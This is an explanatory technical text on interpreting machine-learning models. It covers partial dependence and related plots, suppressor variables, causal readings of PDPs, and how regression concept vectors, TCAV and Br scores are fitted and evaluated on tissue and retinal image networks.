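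If the model changes and the data stay the same, the PDP changes by at most the largest difference between the old and new models' predictions at any input, including inputs that never occur. For M plots, only realistic inputs count. The limit for ALE depends on the models' slopes and grows with the distance from the lower end of the feature's range.

These limits describe the worst case, so Baniecki and colleagues also tested how much the curves moved in practice. They used a search algorithm to alter the data behind the plots of three neural networks. They could usually change the curves drastically for a diabetes model, but this was often hard for a synthetic dataset. On average, PDPs changed less than M plots.

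In another test, they added random noise to the networks' weights, one layer at a time. A good explanation should change when the model changes this drastically. The PDPs and M plots changed, but in many cases the ALE plots changed much less, so a stable curve is not always a good sign.

### A feature that only cancels noise

Even a perfect model with plenty of data can have a sloping PDP for a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a clinic weighs patients with their clothes on and separately records the weight of the clothes. Body weight is the clothed weight minus the clothing weight. If heavier people do not wear heavier clothes, clothing weight alone is useless for predicting body weight. But a perfect model subtracts it from the clothed weight, so the PDP of clothing weight falls by one kilogram for each extra kilogram of clothing.

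Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an example with the same structure. The target z is −1 or 1, and the features are

x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η,

where η is noise unrelated to z. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly. Its PDP for x₂ has a slope of −1, although x₂ has no statistical association with the target. The M plot of x₂ is flat, because the average of x₁ − x₂ among rows with a given x₂ is the average of z among those rows, which is zero.

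Wilming and colleagues then consider noise that is only partly shared between the two features. If the noise in x₁ and x₂ has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best linear rule is proportional to

x₁ − c(s₁/s₂)x₂.

The PDP of x₂ is flat only when c is zero. With c = 0.8 and s₁ three times s₂, this PDP is 2.4 times as steep as the PDP of x₁, so an analyst who compares slopes might rank the suppressor first. This ranking depends on the units. In this example, a one-standard-deviation change in x₂ always moves the prediction less than a one-standard-deviation change in x₁, but rescaling does not remove the suppressor's effect.

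Wilming and colleagues define an important feature as one with a statistical association with the target, and by that definition the PDP is misleading. The definition is debatable, since removing x₂, the clothing weight, would make the model worse. The PDP correctly shows that the model subtracts x₂. It would be wrong only if taken as evidence that people in heavier clothes weigh less. The M plot correctly shows that they don't, but it would not reveal that the model uses clothing weight at all. The same kind of noise, called a distractor, also affects directions fitted to a network's activations.

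### From prediction to intervention

A relationship can be real and well estimated without being causal in the direction the plot suggests. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives the example of students whose grades depend on how long they study. If a model used grades to predict hours of study, its PDP would show predicted hours rising with grades. But raising everyone's grades by a few points would not change how long they had studied.

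Zhao and Hastie point out that partial dependence nevertheless has the same formula as the back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1993 to calculate causal effects from data without an experiment. Write do(x) for an intervention that sets the plotted feature to x for everyone, and let c stand for the values of the other features. The average outcome after the intervention is

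E[Y | do(x)] = Σ E[Y | do(x), c] · P(c | do(x)),

with the sum running over all values of c. Three substitutions turn this into partial dependence:

1. If the plotted feature does not affect any of the other features, setting it to x leaves their distribution as it was. P(c | do(x)) is then simply P(c).
2. If the other features account for everything that influences both the plotted feature and the outcome, people with the same c have the same average outcome whether someone set their feature to x or it was x already. E[Y | do(x), c] is then E[Y | x, c].
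3. If the model is accurate, its prediction f(x, c) equals E[Y | x, c].

The result is Σ f(x, c) · P(c), which is the partial dependence at x. Friedman chose the marginal distribution for a different reason, to recover the terms of additive and multiplicative models.

Pearl's back-door criterion expresses the first two conditions using a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The textbook chapter *PDP and Causal Interpretation* explains that intervening on a variable removes the arrows that point into it. A back-door path is any route between the plotted feature and the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the feature. If age raises both cholesterol and the risk of heart disease, then cholesterol ← age → disease is a back-door path, and including age in the model blocks it. If a common cause is missing from the data, its path stays open and the PDP mixes its influence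 with the effect of the plotted feature.

Adding more features does not always help. If either smoke or steam can set off an alarm, the two may be unrelated in general, but when the alarm has rung, the absence of smoke makes steam more likely. Including a common effect like the alarm in the model can therefore create an association between its causes. A PDP adjusts for every other feature in the model, including any that should be left out.

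Zhao and Hastie apply this to house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that air pollution does not affect any of the other features, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that these features block all the back-door paths. The PDPs from three learning algorithms are roughly flat until nitrogen oxides reach about 0.67 parts per ten million, and then drop. The ICE curves of a random forest drop at the same point. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal and note that their assumptions rest on their own judgement.

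In raw data on 39,797 online news articles, those with emotionally extreme titles had up to 30 per cent more shares. In the PDP, which adjusts for the articles' other features, they had at most 10 per cent more. Editors usually settle the title late in the publication process, so it is reasonable to treat the other features as possible causes of the title rather than its effects.

The model must also be accurate for its PDP to describe the world. When three algorithms were used to predict the fuel economy of 398 cars, their PDPs differed on whether the effect of acceleration was rising or falling, and at most one direction can be right at any given point. Zhao and Hastie recommend using PDPs to suggest causal hypotheses, then testing them with an experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

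Brief descriptions of PDPs can easily obscure these conditions. Wright and colleagues write in their guide for epidemiologists that a PDP "elucidates the nature of the relationship between target and feature". A reader looking for causes of disease could take "relationship" to mean a causal effect, but a PDP shows a causal effect only if all the conditions above hold.

### When adjustment hides an effect

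A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. Suppose doctors toss a coin to decide who receives a drug. The drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points, each point adds half a percentage point to the risk of a stroke, and the drug has no other effect. The drug then lowers the risk by 5 percentage points.

An accurate model given both the drug and blood pressure as inputs predicts the risk from blood pressure alone, because the drug adds no information once blood pressure is known. Changing the drug column while keeping blood pressure fixed therefore leaves the predictions the same. The drug's PDP is flat, and a reader might conclude that an effective drug does nothing.

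The flat curve correctly shows the drug's direct effect, the part that does not pass through blood pressure. To estimate the total effect, which also includes the part that does, the analyst can train a new model without blood pressure. Since the coin toss rules out common causes, the new model's PDP falls by 5 percentage points.

Direct and total effects can also have opposite signs. In the Boston data, a scatterplot shows higher house prices further from the employment centres, but the random forest's PDP falls as distance increases. Zhao and Hastie suggest that moving outwards raises prices through other features, such as lower crime, but that people pay more for the area closer to work when two areas are otherwise identical. The PDP falls substantially only near the centres. They read the total effect from the scatterplot, which is valid only if nothing else influences both distance and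 price.

### Causal dependence plots

Retraining shows the total effect in a different model, which is no help to an auditor who has to explain the existing one. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, keep the model and change how the artificial rows are made. The analyst supplies a causal model of the features, with equations for how each depends on the others, and then proceeds as follows:

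1. Set the plotted feature to a grid value in one row.
2. Use the causal model to work out how that row's other features would change as a result.
3. Run the prediction model on the changed row.
4. Repeat for all rows and grid values, and average the predictions at each grid value.

Loftus and colleagues call the result a total dependence plot. They illustrate it with parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S, generated by

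F = 2P³ + noise and S = F − P² + noise.

Take a row with P = 0.5 and F = 0.35. The equation for funding predicts 0.25, so the noise in this row is 0.10. If P rises to 1, funding becomes 2 + 0.10 = 2.10. With the true function F − P² as the prediction model, the predictions are:

| | Income | Funding | Predicted salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Row for the PDP | 1 | 0.35 | −0.65 |
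| Row for total dependence | 1 | 2.10 | 1.10 |

Higher income lowers the predicted salary if funding stays the same and raises it if funding responds. The PDP shows only the lower value.

Loftus and colleagues prove that a PDP with its ICE curves always shows what they call natural direct dependence. To measure this, one intervenes on the plotted feature and then resets every feature it affects to its observed value. The result is the same rows one gets by overwriting only the plotted feature's column, as a PDP does. The PDP therefore has a causal meaning even when the back-door criterion fails, but that meaning concerns the model's prediction and not necessarily the outcome.

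In the salary example, the true direct effect of income on the outcome is negative, but the PDP of a random forest trained on these data shows the average prediction rising with income. Income and funding are strongly correlated, so the effect of income in the forest probably includes some of the effect of funding.

Total and direct dependence also show opposite trends in a dataset of protein levels in human cells. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the level of one protein from the others and used a causal diagram from earlier biological research. As the protein PKA increased, the total dependence plot rose, while the PDP, the ALE plot and the SHAP values fell overall. A biologist who wanted to know what the network predicts after a change in PKA would need the total dependence plot, because other proteins in the cell respond to PKA.

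A total dependence plot also works for a variable that is not an input to the predictive model, if the causal model contains it. A lender might leave an applicant's ethnicity out of a loan model that still uses postcode and income. A PDP cannot show the effect of ethnicity in that model, but a total dependence plot can show whether predictions change with ethnicity through the features it affects.

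All of this depends on the causal model the analyst supplies. In simulations, different causal models produced different plots for the same prediction model, and a wrong causal model could produce a misleading plot. When the causal structure is uncertain, Loftus and colleagues draw the range of curves from several candidate models. For the salary example, they include a causal model in which income has no effect on funding. This model gives one end of the range, where total dependence equals direct dependence and the total dependence plot is the same as the PDP.

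## How a regression concept vector is fitted

The plots in the previous sections need a variable that is an input to the model, or one that a causal model links to the inputs. The area of the cell nuclei in a tissue image is neither, because the network's inputs are pixels. To see how the network responds to larger nuclei, an analyst can instead fit a regression concept vector (RCV), the direction in a layer's activations along which nucleus area increases. RCVs build on an earlier method for concepts that are either present or absent.

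### Concepts that are present or absent

Kim and colleagues represent a concept by a concept activation vector (CAV). To find one for stripes, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the trained network and records the activations of one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier, adjusting weights w and a constant b to make w · a + b positive for activations a from striped pictures and negative for those from random ones. The points where the sum is zero form a flat boundary between the two sets. The CAV is w, which points at right angles to this boundary, towards the striped side. In some of Kim and colleagues' experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough to define a concept. An analyst can also replace the random pictures with examples of a rival concept, such as dots, so that the vector points from dots to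 stripes.

Nucleus area does not fit this scheme well. Tissue patches normally contain nuclei, so there is no natural set of patches without the concept. The analyst could label patches by whether their average nucleus area exceeds a cut-off, say 50 square micrometres. But then patches with averages of 49 and 51 would get opposite labels, while patches with averages of 51 and 120 would get the same one. Even with the cut-off at the median, the labels would account for only about 64 per cent of the variation in the averages if these follow a bell curve.

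Graziani (2021) objects in *Interpretability of Deep Learning for Medical Image Classification* that pathologists use the full range of sizes. A later book chapter on RCVs, *Deep Learning Interpretability*, makes the same point about lesions.

### Choosing what to measure

Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, recommend starting from a question a doctor might ask, such as whether the shape of the nuclei matters to the classification. Candidate concepts can come from grading guidelines, older image-analysis programs and conversations with specialists. If software or an annotator can measure a candidate in the images, it becomes a concept measure. If not, the analyst can use a CAV instead.

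For breast tissue, Graziani and colleagues list the number of cavities and of dividing cells, the density, area and texture of the nuclei, and the colour of the stain. Stain colour depends partly on how the laboratory prepared the slide. A good network should ignore such differences, and measuring the colour lets the analyst check whether it does. *Deep Learning Interpretability* suggests the same kind of check for watermarks at the bottom of medical images.

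In the original experiments, Graziani and colleagues computed six measures from the outlined nuclei and averaged them over each patch:

- area;
- eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 for a long, thin ellipse;
- the Euler number, which is the number of separate pieces in a shape minus the number of holes;
- contrast, which is high when neighbouring pixels differ strongly in brightness;
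- texture correlation, which is high when the brightness of a pixel closely follows that of its neighbours;
- angular second moment (ASM), which is high when the texture is uniform.

A second medical application concerns retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease that can blind premature babies. Doctors look for "plus disease", in which the blood vessels of the retina become wide and twisted. In *Improved interpretability for computer-aided severity assessment of Retinopathy of Prematurity*, Graziani, Brown and colleagues studied a network that classifies images as normal, pre-plus or plus. Earlier research had produced many vessel measures, and combining 11 properties with 13 statistics gave 143 candidates. The researchers ranked the candidates by how much each helped a random forest detect the disease, over 100 random splits of the data, and kept six that describe vessel width, curvature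 and tortuosity. The tortuosity index divides a vessel's length by the straight-line distance between its ends, so a 12-millimetre vessel whose ends are 10 millimetres apart scores 1.2.

This selection is suited to testing whether the network has learned what doctors look for. It would not reveal that a network relies on something else, because it keeps only measures that already predict the diagnosis. Radiology also has ready-made measures, called radiomic features, and *UBS* (2019) uses RCVs to study how these features affect the predictions of deep networks.

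### From measurements to a direction

With a concept measure in hand, the analyst fits the RCV as follows:

1. Compute the measure c for each example image.
2. Run the images through the trained network and record the activations of one layer.
3. Set some images aside and fit a linear regression to the rest, with the activations as inputs and c as the target.
4. Calculate R² on the images set aside.
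5. Divide the regression weights by their length, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

The example images need not come from the network's training data. Graziani and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 network on more than 40,000 patches to recognize tumours, and it reached 92 per cent accuracy. For the regression, they used 300 patches from a different collection, which had outlines of the nuclei but no tumour labels.

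Suppose a layer has two activations, and four patches produce the activations (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1). Their mean nucleus areas, in some unit, are 3, 4, 7 and 10. The formula

c = 3a₁ + 4a₂

fits all four patches exactly. The weights (3, 4) have length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the RCV is (3/5, 4/5) = (0.6, 0.8).

A step of length 1 along this vector takes the third patch from (1, 1) to (1.6, 1.8) and raises its predicted area by 5, from 7 to 12. A step of the same length along a₂ alone would raise the prediction by only 4, and one along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the RCV, would not change it. The prediction rises fastest along the RCV. Dividing by the length removes the units, so measuring area in pixels or square micrometres gives the same vector.

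A classifier would have less information to fit. If the analyst labelled the first two patches "small" and the last two "large", the boundaries 3a₁ + 4a₂ = 5.5 and a₁ + a₂ = 1.5 would both separate the two groups perfectly. The first boundary gives the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the second gives (0.71, 0.71). The analyst would need the measured areas to tell which direction is better.

Graziani and colleagues checked the procedure on a small network for handwritten digits, using the number of black pixels and the number of white pixels as the concepts. The two counts always add up to the same total, so their RCVs should point in opposite directions, and the angle between them was 180 degrees. Any correct least-squares program would pass this test, so it shows only that the program works. In a more useful check, they regressed random numbers on the activations and got an R² of zero or less,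 compared with values of about 0.9 for the shape of the digits.

### More activations than patches

Real layers are much larger. A layer in an image network typically consists of channels, each of which applies one pattern detector at every position in the image and outputs a grid of activations. The first layer of ResNet-101, conv1, has 64 channels with grids of 112 by 112, so it outputs about 803,000 numbers for each patch. A late layer, res5a, has 2,048 channels with grids of 7 by 7, so it outputs about 100,000. Kim and colleagues, and Graziani and colleagues in their first paper, flattened these grids into one long list. Fitting the regression then requires estimating at least 100,000 weights from 300 patches.

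The same problem appears when the regression is fitted to only the third patch of the example, which has activations (1, 1) and area 7. The weights (3, 4), (7, 0) and (0, 7) all fit it perfectly, although they point in very different directions. Least-squares programs commonly choose the shortest weight vector that fits exactly, which here is (3.5, 3.5). For the fourth patch, whose true area is 10, the four sets of weights predict 10, 14, 7 and 10.5. R² on the fitting data cannot distinguish between them, so held-out patches are needed to show whether the regression has found a real relationship between activations and area.

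Graziani and colleagues describe R² as a measure of performance on unseen data. Their values for flattened layers, between 0.26 and 0.50, are consistent with that, because an exact fit would give an R² of 1 on the fitting patches. The 2020 paper suggests that around 30 example images may be enough. That seems optimistic for a regression, because setting aside a fifth of them would leave only six for calculating R².

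### Pooling over the image

Pooling reduces each channel's grid to a single number, either the largest or the average activation. A grid with the values 0, 0, 4 and 0 has a maximum of 4 and an average of 1, while both are 1 for a grid of four 1s. Max pooling therefore measures the strongest response anywhere in the patch, and average pooling measures the overall response. At res5a, either method reduces about 100,000 inputs to 2,048. Pooling also saves memory, as Schwalbe notes, but it discards the concept's position in the image.

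Average pooling discards more information than flattening does, although Graziani argues that flattening loses the two-dimensional structure of the image by leaving the regression without information about which activations were neighbours. A regression on averaged channels is the same as a regression on the flattened list with the same weight for every position in a channel, so it can never fit the training patches better than the unrestricted version. Its advantage on new patches comes from having fewer weights to estimate and the reasonable assumption that a large nucleus counts the same wherever it lies.

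The table shows the R² that Graziani and colleagues report for nucleus area. The layers run from the input towards the output.

| Layer | Channels | No pooling | Max pooling | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 64 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| res2a | 256 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| res2b | 256 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| res2c | 256 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| res3a | 512 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
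| res4a | 1,024 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| res5a | 2,048 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

At res5a, both max pooling and average pooling improve the fit, including for the three texture measures. R² for ASM rises from 0.50 to 0.70 with max pooling and to 0.62 with average pooling.

The pattern is quite different in the early layers. Graziani and colleagues tested four concepts at seven layers, and across these 28 combinations, max pooling lowered R² in 12 and average pooling lowered it in 20. These results do not support, for all layers, their conclusion that pooling "leads to more robust RCVs for all concepts".

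They do not explain the drop, but the number of channels may be part of the reason. Least squares is most erratic when there are about as many inputs as examples. It then has just enough weights to fit every example, often with huge positive and negative values that cancel out on those examples but not on new ones. The res2 layers have 256 channels, close to the number of patches available for fitting. With many more channels than patches, many weight vectors fit exactly, and the shortest is usually less extreme.

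This cannot explain the zero for average pooling at conv1, which has only 64 channels. A possible explanation is that the activations came from before the layer's nonlinear function. They would then be weighted sums of pixel colours, and averaging them over the whole patch would leave little more than the patch's average red, green and blue. Those three averages would carry little information about the size of the nuclei.

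In the first paper, Graziani and colleagues concluded that the network learned most of the concepts in its early layers. Without pooling, R² for area is already 0.32 at conv1. But each unit in this layer takes input from only 7 by 7 pixels, an area too small to contain a typical nucleus at this magnification. The regression there probably relies on something that accompanies large nuclei, such as the amount of dark stain in the patch.

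### Ridge regression

The second remedy in the 2020 paper is ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. It chooses the weights v that minimize

Σ (c − v · a)² + λ · (v₁² + v₂² + … + v_m²),

where the first sum runs over the example images and m is the number of activations. If λ is zero, this is ordinary least squares. As λ grows, the weights shrink, and fits that depend on huge weights cancelling each other become too costly.

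Ridge regression changes the direction of the RCV because it shrinks some weights more than others. Shrinking them all by the same factor would have no effect, since the last step divides the weights by their length. Suppose that c = 3a₁ + 4a₂ holds exactly, that a₁ and a₂ are uncorrelated, and that their squared deviations from their means add up to 10 for a₁ and 90 for a₂. Ridge regression multiplies each weight by S/(S + λ), where S is that activation's sum of squared deviations. With λ = 10, the weights become 3 × 10/20 = 1.5 and 4 × 90/100 = 3.6, and the unit vector becomes (0.38, 0.92) instead of (0.6, 0.8). The penalty therefore turns the vector towards activations that vary a lot. With 300 patches and thousands of activations, the penalty is often worth using anyway, but the RCV then depends on λ as well as on the data.

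Graziani and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to a million. For the breast tissue, they report ridge results for two texture measures, with pooling and λ = 100. At res3a, R² for ASM was 0.64, compared with 0.52 for the better of the two pooled fits without a penalty. At res5a, it rose only from 0.70 to 0.71. For texture correlation, R² rose by 0.06 at res3a and 0.04 at res5a.

In the retinopathy network, they compared the two kinds of regression at an early layer called Mixed3b, for two measures of vessel width:

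| Measure and regression | No pooling | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Width at points along the vessel, least squares | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Width at points along the vessel, ridge | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Width by vessel segment, least squares | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Width by vessel segment, ridge | 0.59 | 0.75 |

For both measures, pooling raised R² more than ridge regression did, and combining the two gave the best results. The best λ was 10,000 without pooling and 1 with it, as one would expect if pooling had already removed most of the surplus weights. However, the gain from ridge regression after pooling is uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper least squares with average pooling at this layer has an R² of 0.80 for the first measure and 0.74 for the second, almost the same as the ridge results.

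Choosing λ also requires separate data. If an analyst tries many values and keeps the one with the highest R² on the held-out images, that R² is slightly too high. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) avoids this problem when it regresses chess concepts on a chess-playing network's activations. It uses a related penalty that sets many weights to zero, chooses the size of the penalty on a validation set and measures accuracy on a separate test set.

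The chess study also repeats each regression with the network's raw input in place of the activations. If the input predicts a concept as well as a layer does, the network may have done nothing to compute the concept. The R² tables for breast tissue and retinas lack this comparison, so they do not show how much better the layers predict a concept than the raw pixels would.

Both remedies are still used for newer networks. A language model produces a separate list of activations for each token, which is a word or part of a word. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares ways of pooling these lists into one per sentence and describes ridge regression as a common way to find the direction.

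### Adjusted R²

Graziani and colleagues also report adjusted R², which lowers R² according to the number of inputs:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) · (n − 1)/(n − p − 1),

where n is the number of examples and p the number of inputs. For nucleus area at conv1 with max pooling, n is 300, p is 64 and R² is 0.34. The adjusted value is 1 − 0.66 × 299/235 = 0.16. For contrast, 0.24 falls to 0.04.

With 300 patches, 64 columns of pure noise would reach an R² of about 0.21 on average on the fitting data, and the adjustment corrects for this. Noise does not inflate R² on held-out patches. If the 0.34 was measured on unseen data, as the paper's definition of R² implies, the adjustment is unnecessary and the adjusted value of 0.16 is too low.

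The formula also fails when there are more inputs than examples, because n − p − 1 becomes negative. Graziani and colleagues therefore use it only at conv1 for the breast tissue. They had far more retinal images, and they attribute the small effect of the adjustment on those, 0.01 or less in nearly every case, to the size of the dataset. This is plausible for the first layer but not for the last layer tested, Mixed5c, which has 1,024 channels. With about 2,160 images, the formula would lower an R² of 0.76 to 0.54, but the published adjusted value is still 0.76. In one case the adjusted value is higher than R², which is impossible under the formula. R² on held-out images is easier to interpret and works for any number of channels.

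### Vessels at different depths

For the retinal images, R² changes little from layer to layer. These are the values with average pooling and least squares:

| Measure | conv1 | Mixed3b | Mixed4b | Mixed4c | Mixed5c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean width at points | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Median curvature | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Mean tortuosity | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

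The high values at conv1 are less surprising given the network's input, which is a map of the retinal vessels that another network makes from each photograph. The width and curvature measures come from the same kind of map, so even simple pattern detectors have a good chance of picking them up.

The earlier retinopathy study fitted separate regressions for normal eyes and for eyes with plus disease. Graziani and colleagues found that the regressions improved in deeper layers, but in normal eyes the R² for tortuosity was so low that they set it to zero in the plot. It was probably low because vessels in normal eyes are all fairly straight, which leaves little variation to predict. In the 2020 paper, which combined the two groups, R² for median tortuosity reached 0.75. The wider range of values probably helped, but activations that only separate healthy eyes from diseased ones might also have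 raised R².

### Concepts that the regression did not find

The regressions fitted poorly for two of the six measures for breast tissue. Graziani and colleagues repeated the regressions three times, and R² for the Euler number averaged close to zero and varied widely between repetitions. They suspected that its RCVs were random directions. Eccentricity also had a low R² with wide confidence intervals. In the 2020 paper, they dropped both measures as inappropriate to the task.

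The poor result for the Euler number may be due to the measure itself. A solid shape in one piece always has an Euler number of 1, so the average over a patch of outlined nuclei hardly varies unless some outlines contain holes or gaps. Without that variation, the regression has almost nothing to predict, whatever the network has learned.

Eccentricity does vary between nuclei, and a linear regression can predict it from the activations of some networks. In the network for handwritten digits, its R² was 0.91 when the task was to tell zeros from ones, which differ greatly in elongation. The tumour network may not have used the shape of nuclei, since eccentricity had a correlation of only −0.15 with its output. But a low R² does not prove that the layer lacks information about eccentricity. The activations might encode it nonlinearly, and Graziani and colleagues acknowledge in the retinopathy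 study that a nonlinear regression could succeed where a linear one fails. Averaging over each patch may also hide a few very elongated nuclei among many round ones.

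## How the vector becomes a relevance score

A layer's activations can predict nucleus area well even if the network's tumour probability doesn't depend on area, because later layers may not use that information. Graziani and colleagues therefore compute how steeply the network's output changes along the RCV for each of many images, then combine these slopes into one score per concept.

### The slope for one image

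The sensitivity score of an image is

S = ∇f · v,

where f is the network's output, ∇f is its gradient with respect to the layer's activations, and v is the RCV with length 1. A positive S means that the output rises along the RCV, and a negative S means that it falls.

For v = (0.6, 0.8) from the previous section, three images with gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have sensitivities of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.4.

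This step doesn't require concept measures. In the 2018 breast tissue study, the sensitivities came from 300 patches of the tumour collection, not from the patches with outlined nuclei. Computing each gradient takes one backward pass from the output to the chosen layer, the same calculation used in training.

For a network with one output, f is a probability p. For a network with several classes, Graziani and colleagues use each class's logit, the raw score before the network converts the scores to probabilities. The choice affects the size of the sensitivity but not its sign, because the slope of a probability is p(1 − p) times the slope of its logit. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so patches with probabilities near 0 or 1 have very small sensitivities when f is a probability.

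A pathologist could look at the sensitivities for a single patch to see which concepts raise or lower its tumour probability. Graziani and colleagues also suggest looking for outliers, which may be difficult training images or slides that another hospital stained differently.

### Two ways to combine the slopes

The TCAV score, which Kim and colleagues introduced together with concept activation vectors, is the share of images of a class with a positive sensitivity:

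TCAV = (number of images with S > 0) / (number of images).

In the example, all three sensitivities are positive, so TCAV is 1. It would also be 1 if they were a thousand times smaller. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could account for the size of the sensitivities.

Graziani and colleagues propose such a measure, the bidirectional relevance or Br score:

Br = R² × (mean of S) / (standard deviation of S).

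The sensitivities in the example have a mean of 0.933 and a standard deviation of 0.416, so the mean divided by the standard deviation is 2.24. If the RCV has an R² of 0.8, Br is 0.8 × 2.24 = 1.79. Multiplying by R² reduces the score of a concept that the regression fits badly. Br is called "bidirectional" because it is negative for a concept that lowers the output on average.

In the last step, the analyst scales the Br scores for several concepts to lie between −1 and 1, dividing each score by the largest absolute value among them.

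### Several classes

A model with K classes has K outputs, and a concept can affect each output differently depending on the image's class. Graziani and colleagues arrange the scores in a K × K matrix. The entry in row m and column k is the Br score for output m, computed over the images in class k. The diagonal entries show how the concept affects the output for the correct class, and the other entries show how it affects the outputs for the wrong classes.

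They computed this matrix for a network that recognizes the ten handwritten digits, using eccentricity as the concept and a test set of 30 images. They concluded that a vertically stretched three is more likely to be mistaken for a nine, a seven or a five. They suggest that developers could use such a finding to train the network to rely less on eccentricity for that digit.

The matrix alone doesn't quite support this conclusion. Whether the network classifies a three as a nine depends on the difference between the logits for nine and three. If stretching a three raises the logit for nine by 0.1 and the logit for three by 0.2, both entries can be positive even though the mistake has become less likely. To check for misclassification, an analyst could compute the sensitivity of the difference between the two logits.

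### What the tumour network responds to

In the 2018 study of the ResNet-101 tumour network, Graziani and colleagues repeated the scoring 30 times. They then tested whether the average scores differed from those of a random direction, which they assumed to be 0.5 for TCAV and 0 for Br. Contrast had a TCAV of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, so higher contrast within the nuclei generally raised the tumour probability. Texture correlation had a TCAV of 0.1 and a Br of −1, so higher texture correlation lowered the probability for most patches. Br was almost zero for eccentricity and the Euler number.

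The 2020 paper gives new scores for the four concepts with a reasonable fit. The table combines them with the p-values from 2018.

| Concept | p-value for TCAV, 2018 | p-value for Br, 2018 | TCAV, 2020 | Br, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture correlation | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.01 | −1 |
| ASM (uniform texture) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Contrast | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Area | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
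| Eccentricity | 0.02 | 0.30 | – | – |
| Euler number | 0.01 | 1.0 | – | – |

The three texture measures are consistent, with uneven texture pushing the output towards tumour and smooth texture pushing it away. Graziani and colleagues see this as agreement with the Nottingham grading system, which treats unusually dark nuclei (hyperchromatism) as a sign of abnormality. The match is loose, since a nucleus can be dark and still have an even texture. The 2020 scores are also not independent confirmation, because they come from the same kind of network and the same image collections.

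### What the significance tests establish

Regressing any list of numbers on the activations, even a random list, produces a vector that has a TCAV score. To guard against scores from meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, with different random images. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, with a Bonferroni correction that makes the threshold stricter when there are several tests. Graziani and colleagues use the same test with 30 repetitions and a significance level of 0.01.

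Random directions score 0.5 on average, unless some sensitivities are exactly zero, because each direction is as likely as its opposite. Reversing a vector reverses the sign of every sensitivity, so a score of 0.8 becomes 0.2. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) estimates the average score from random CAVs instead of assuming it is 0.5. An analyst could do the same for RCVs by regressing random numbers on the activations, as *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* does to check the accuracy of its regressions.

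A small p-value shows that the average score reliably differs from 0.5, but the difference may be tiny. Suppose the TCAV score averages 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 30 repetitions the t-statistic is 1.1, which is far from significant. With 500 it is 4.5, which is highly significant, though the concept matters no more than before. The t-test also assumes independent repetitions. If the regressions share many of their 300 patches, the p-values are too small, for the same reason that uncorrected confidence bands around a PDP are too narrow.

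TCAV scores can also vary a lot between runs. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that an analyst may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They prove that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N as the number N of random images grows, and confirm this on image, tabular, text and combined image-text data. However, the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling. They attribute this mainly to images whose sensitivity is close to zero, because a tiny change in the vector can reverse the sign of that sensitivity.

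Suppose 60 of 100 images have clearly positive sensitivities, and the other 40 have similar gradients and sensitivities near zero. A slight turn of the vector can change the sign of all 40 sensitivities at once, so the TCAV score can jump between 0.6 and 1 while the mean sensitivity hardly changes. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging TCAV scores over several runs, each with a modest number of random images, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. They studied vectors from classifiers rather than RCVs, but TCAV counts signs the same way for both.

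Graziani and colleagues present the Euler number as a success for Br. The concept's p-value was 0.01 with TCAV, which just reached the threshold, and 1.0 with Br, so only Br identified it as irrelevant. But Br probably did so because it multiplies the score by R², which was close to zero. An analyst who used TCAV and discarded concepts with a poor R² would have reached the same conclusion.

Multiplying by R² can also give Br the wrong sign, because R² can be negative on held-out data. If R² is −0.1 and the mean divided by the standard deviation is −2, Br is +0.2, even though the concept lowers the output on average. Dropping concepts with a negative R² before computing Br would be safer.

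### Why area has a low TCAV and a positive Br

The 2020 scores for nucleus area seem to contradict each other. A TCAV of 0.34 means larger nuclei would lower the tumour probability in about two thirds of the patches, but a Br of 0.10 means they would raise it on average.

The mean sensitivity can be positive even when most sensitivities are negative, if the positive ones are larger. Three patches with sensitivities of 0.5, −0.1 and −0.1 have a TCAV of 0.33 and a mean of 0.1. But the mean can't be large compared with the spread. When only 34 per cent of the sensitivities are positive, Cantelli's inequality limits the mean to √(0.34/0.66), or about 0.72, standard deviations.

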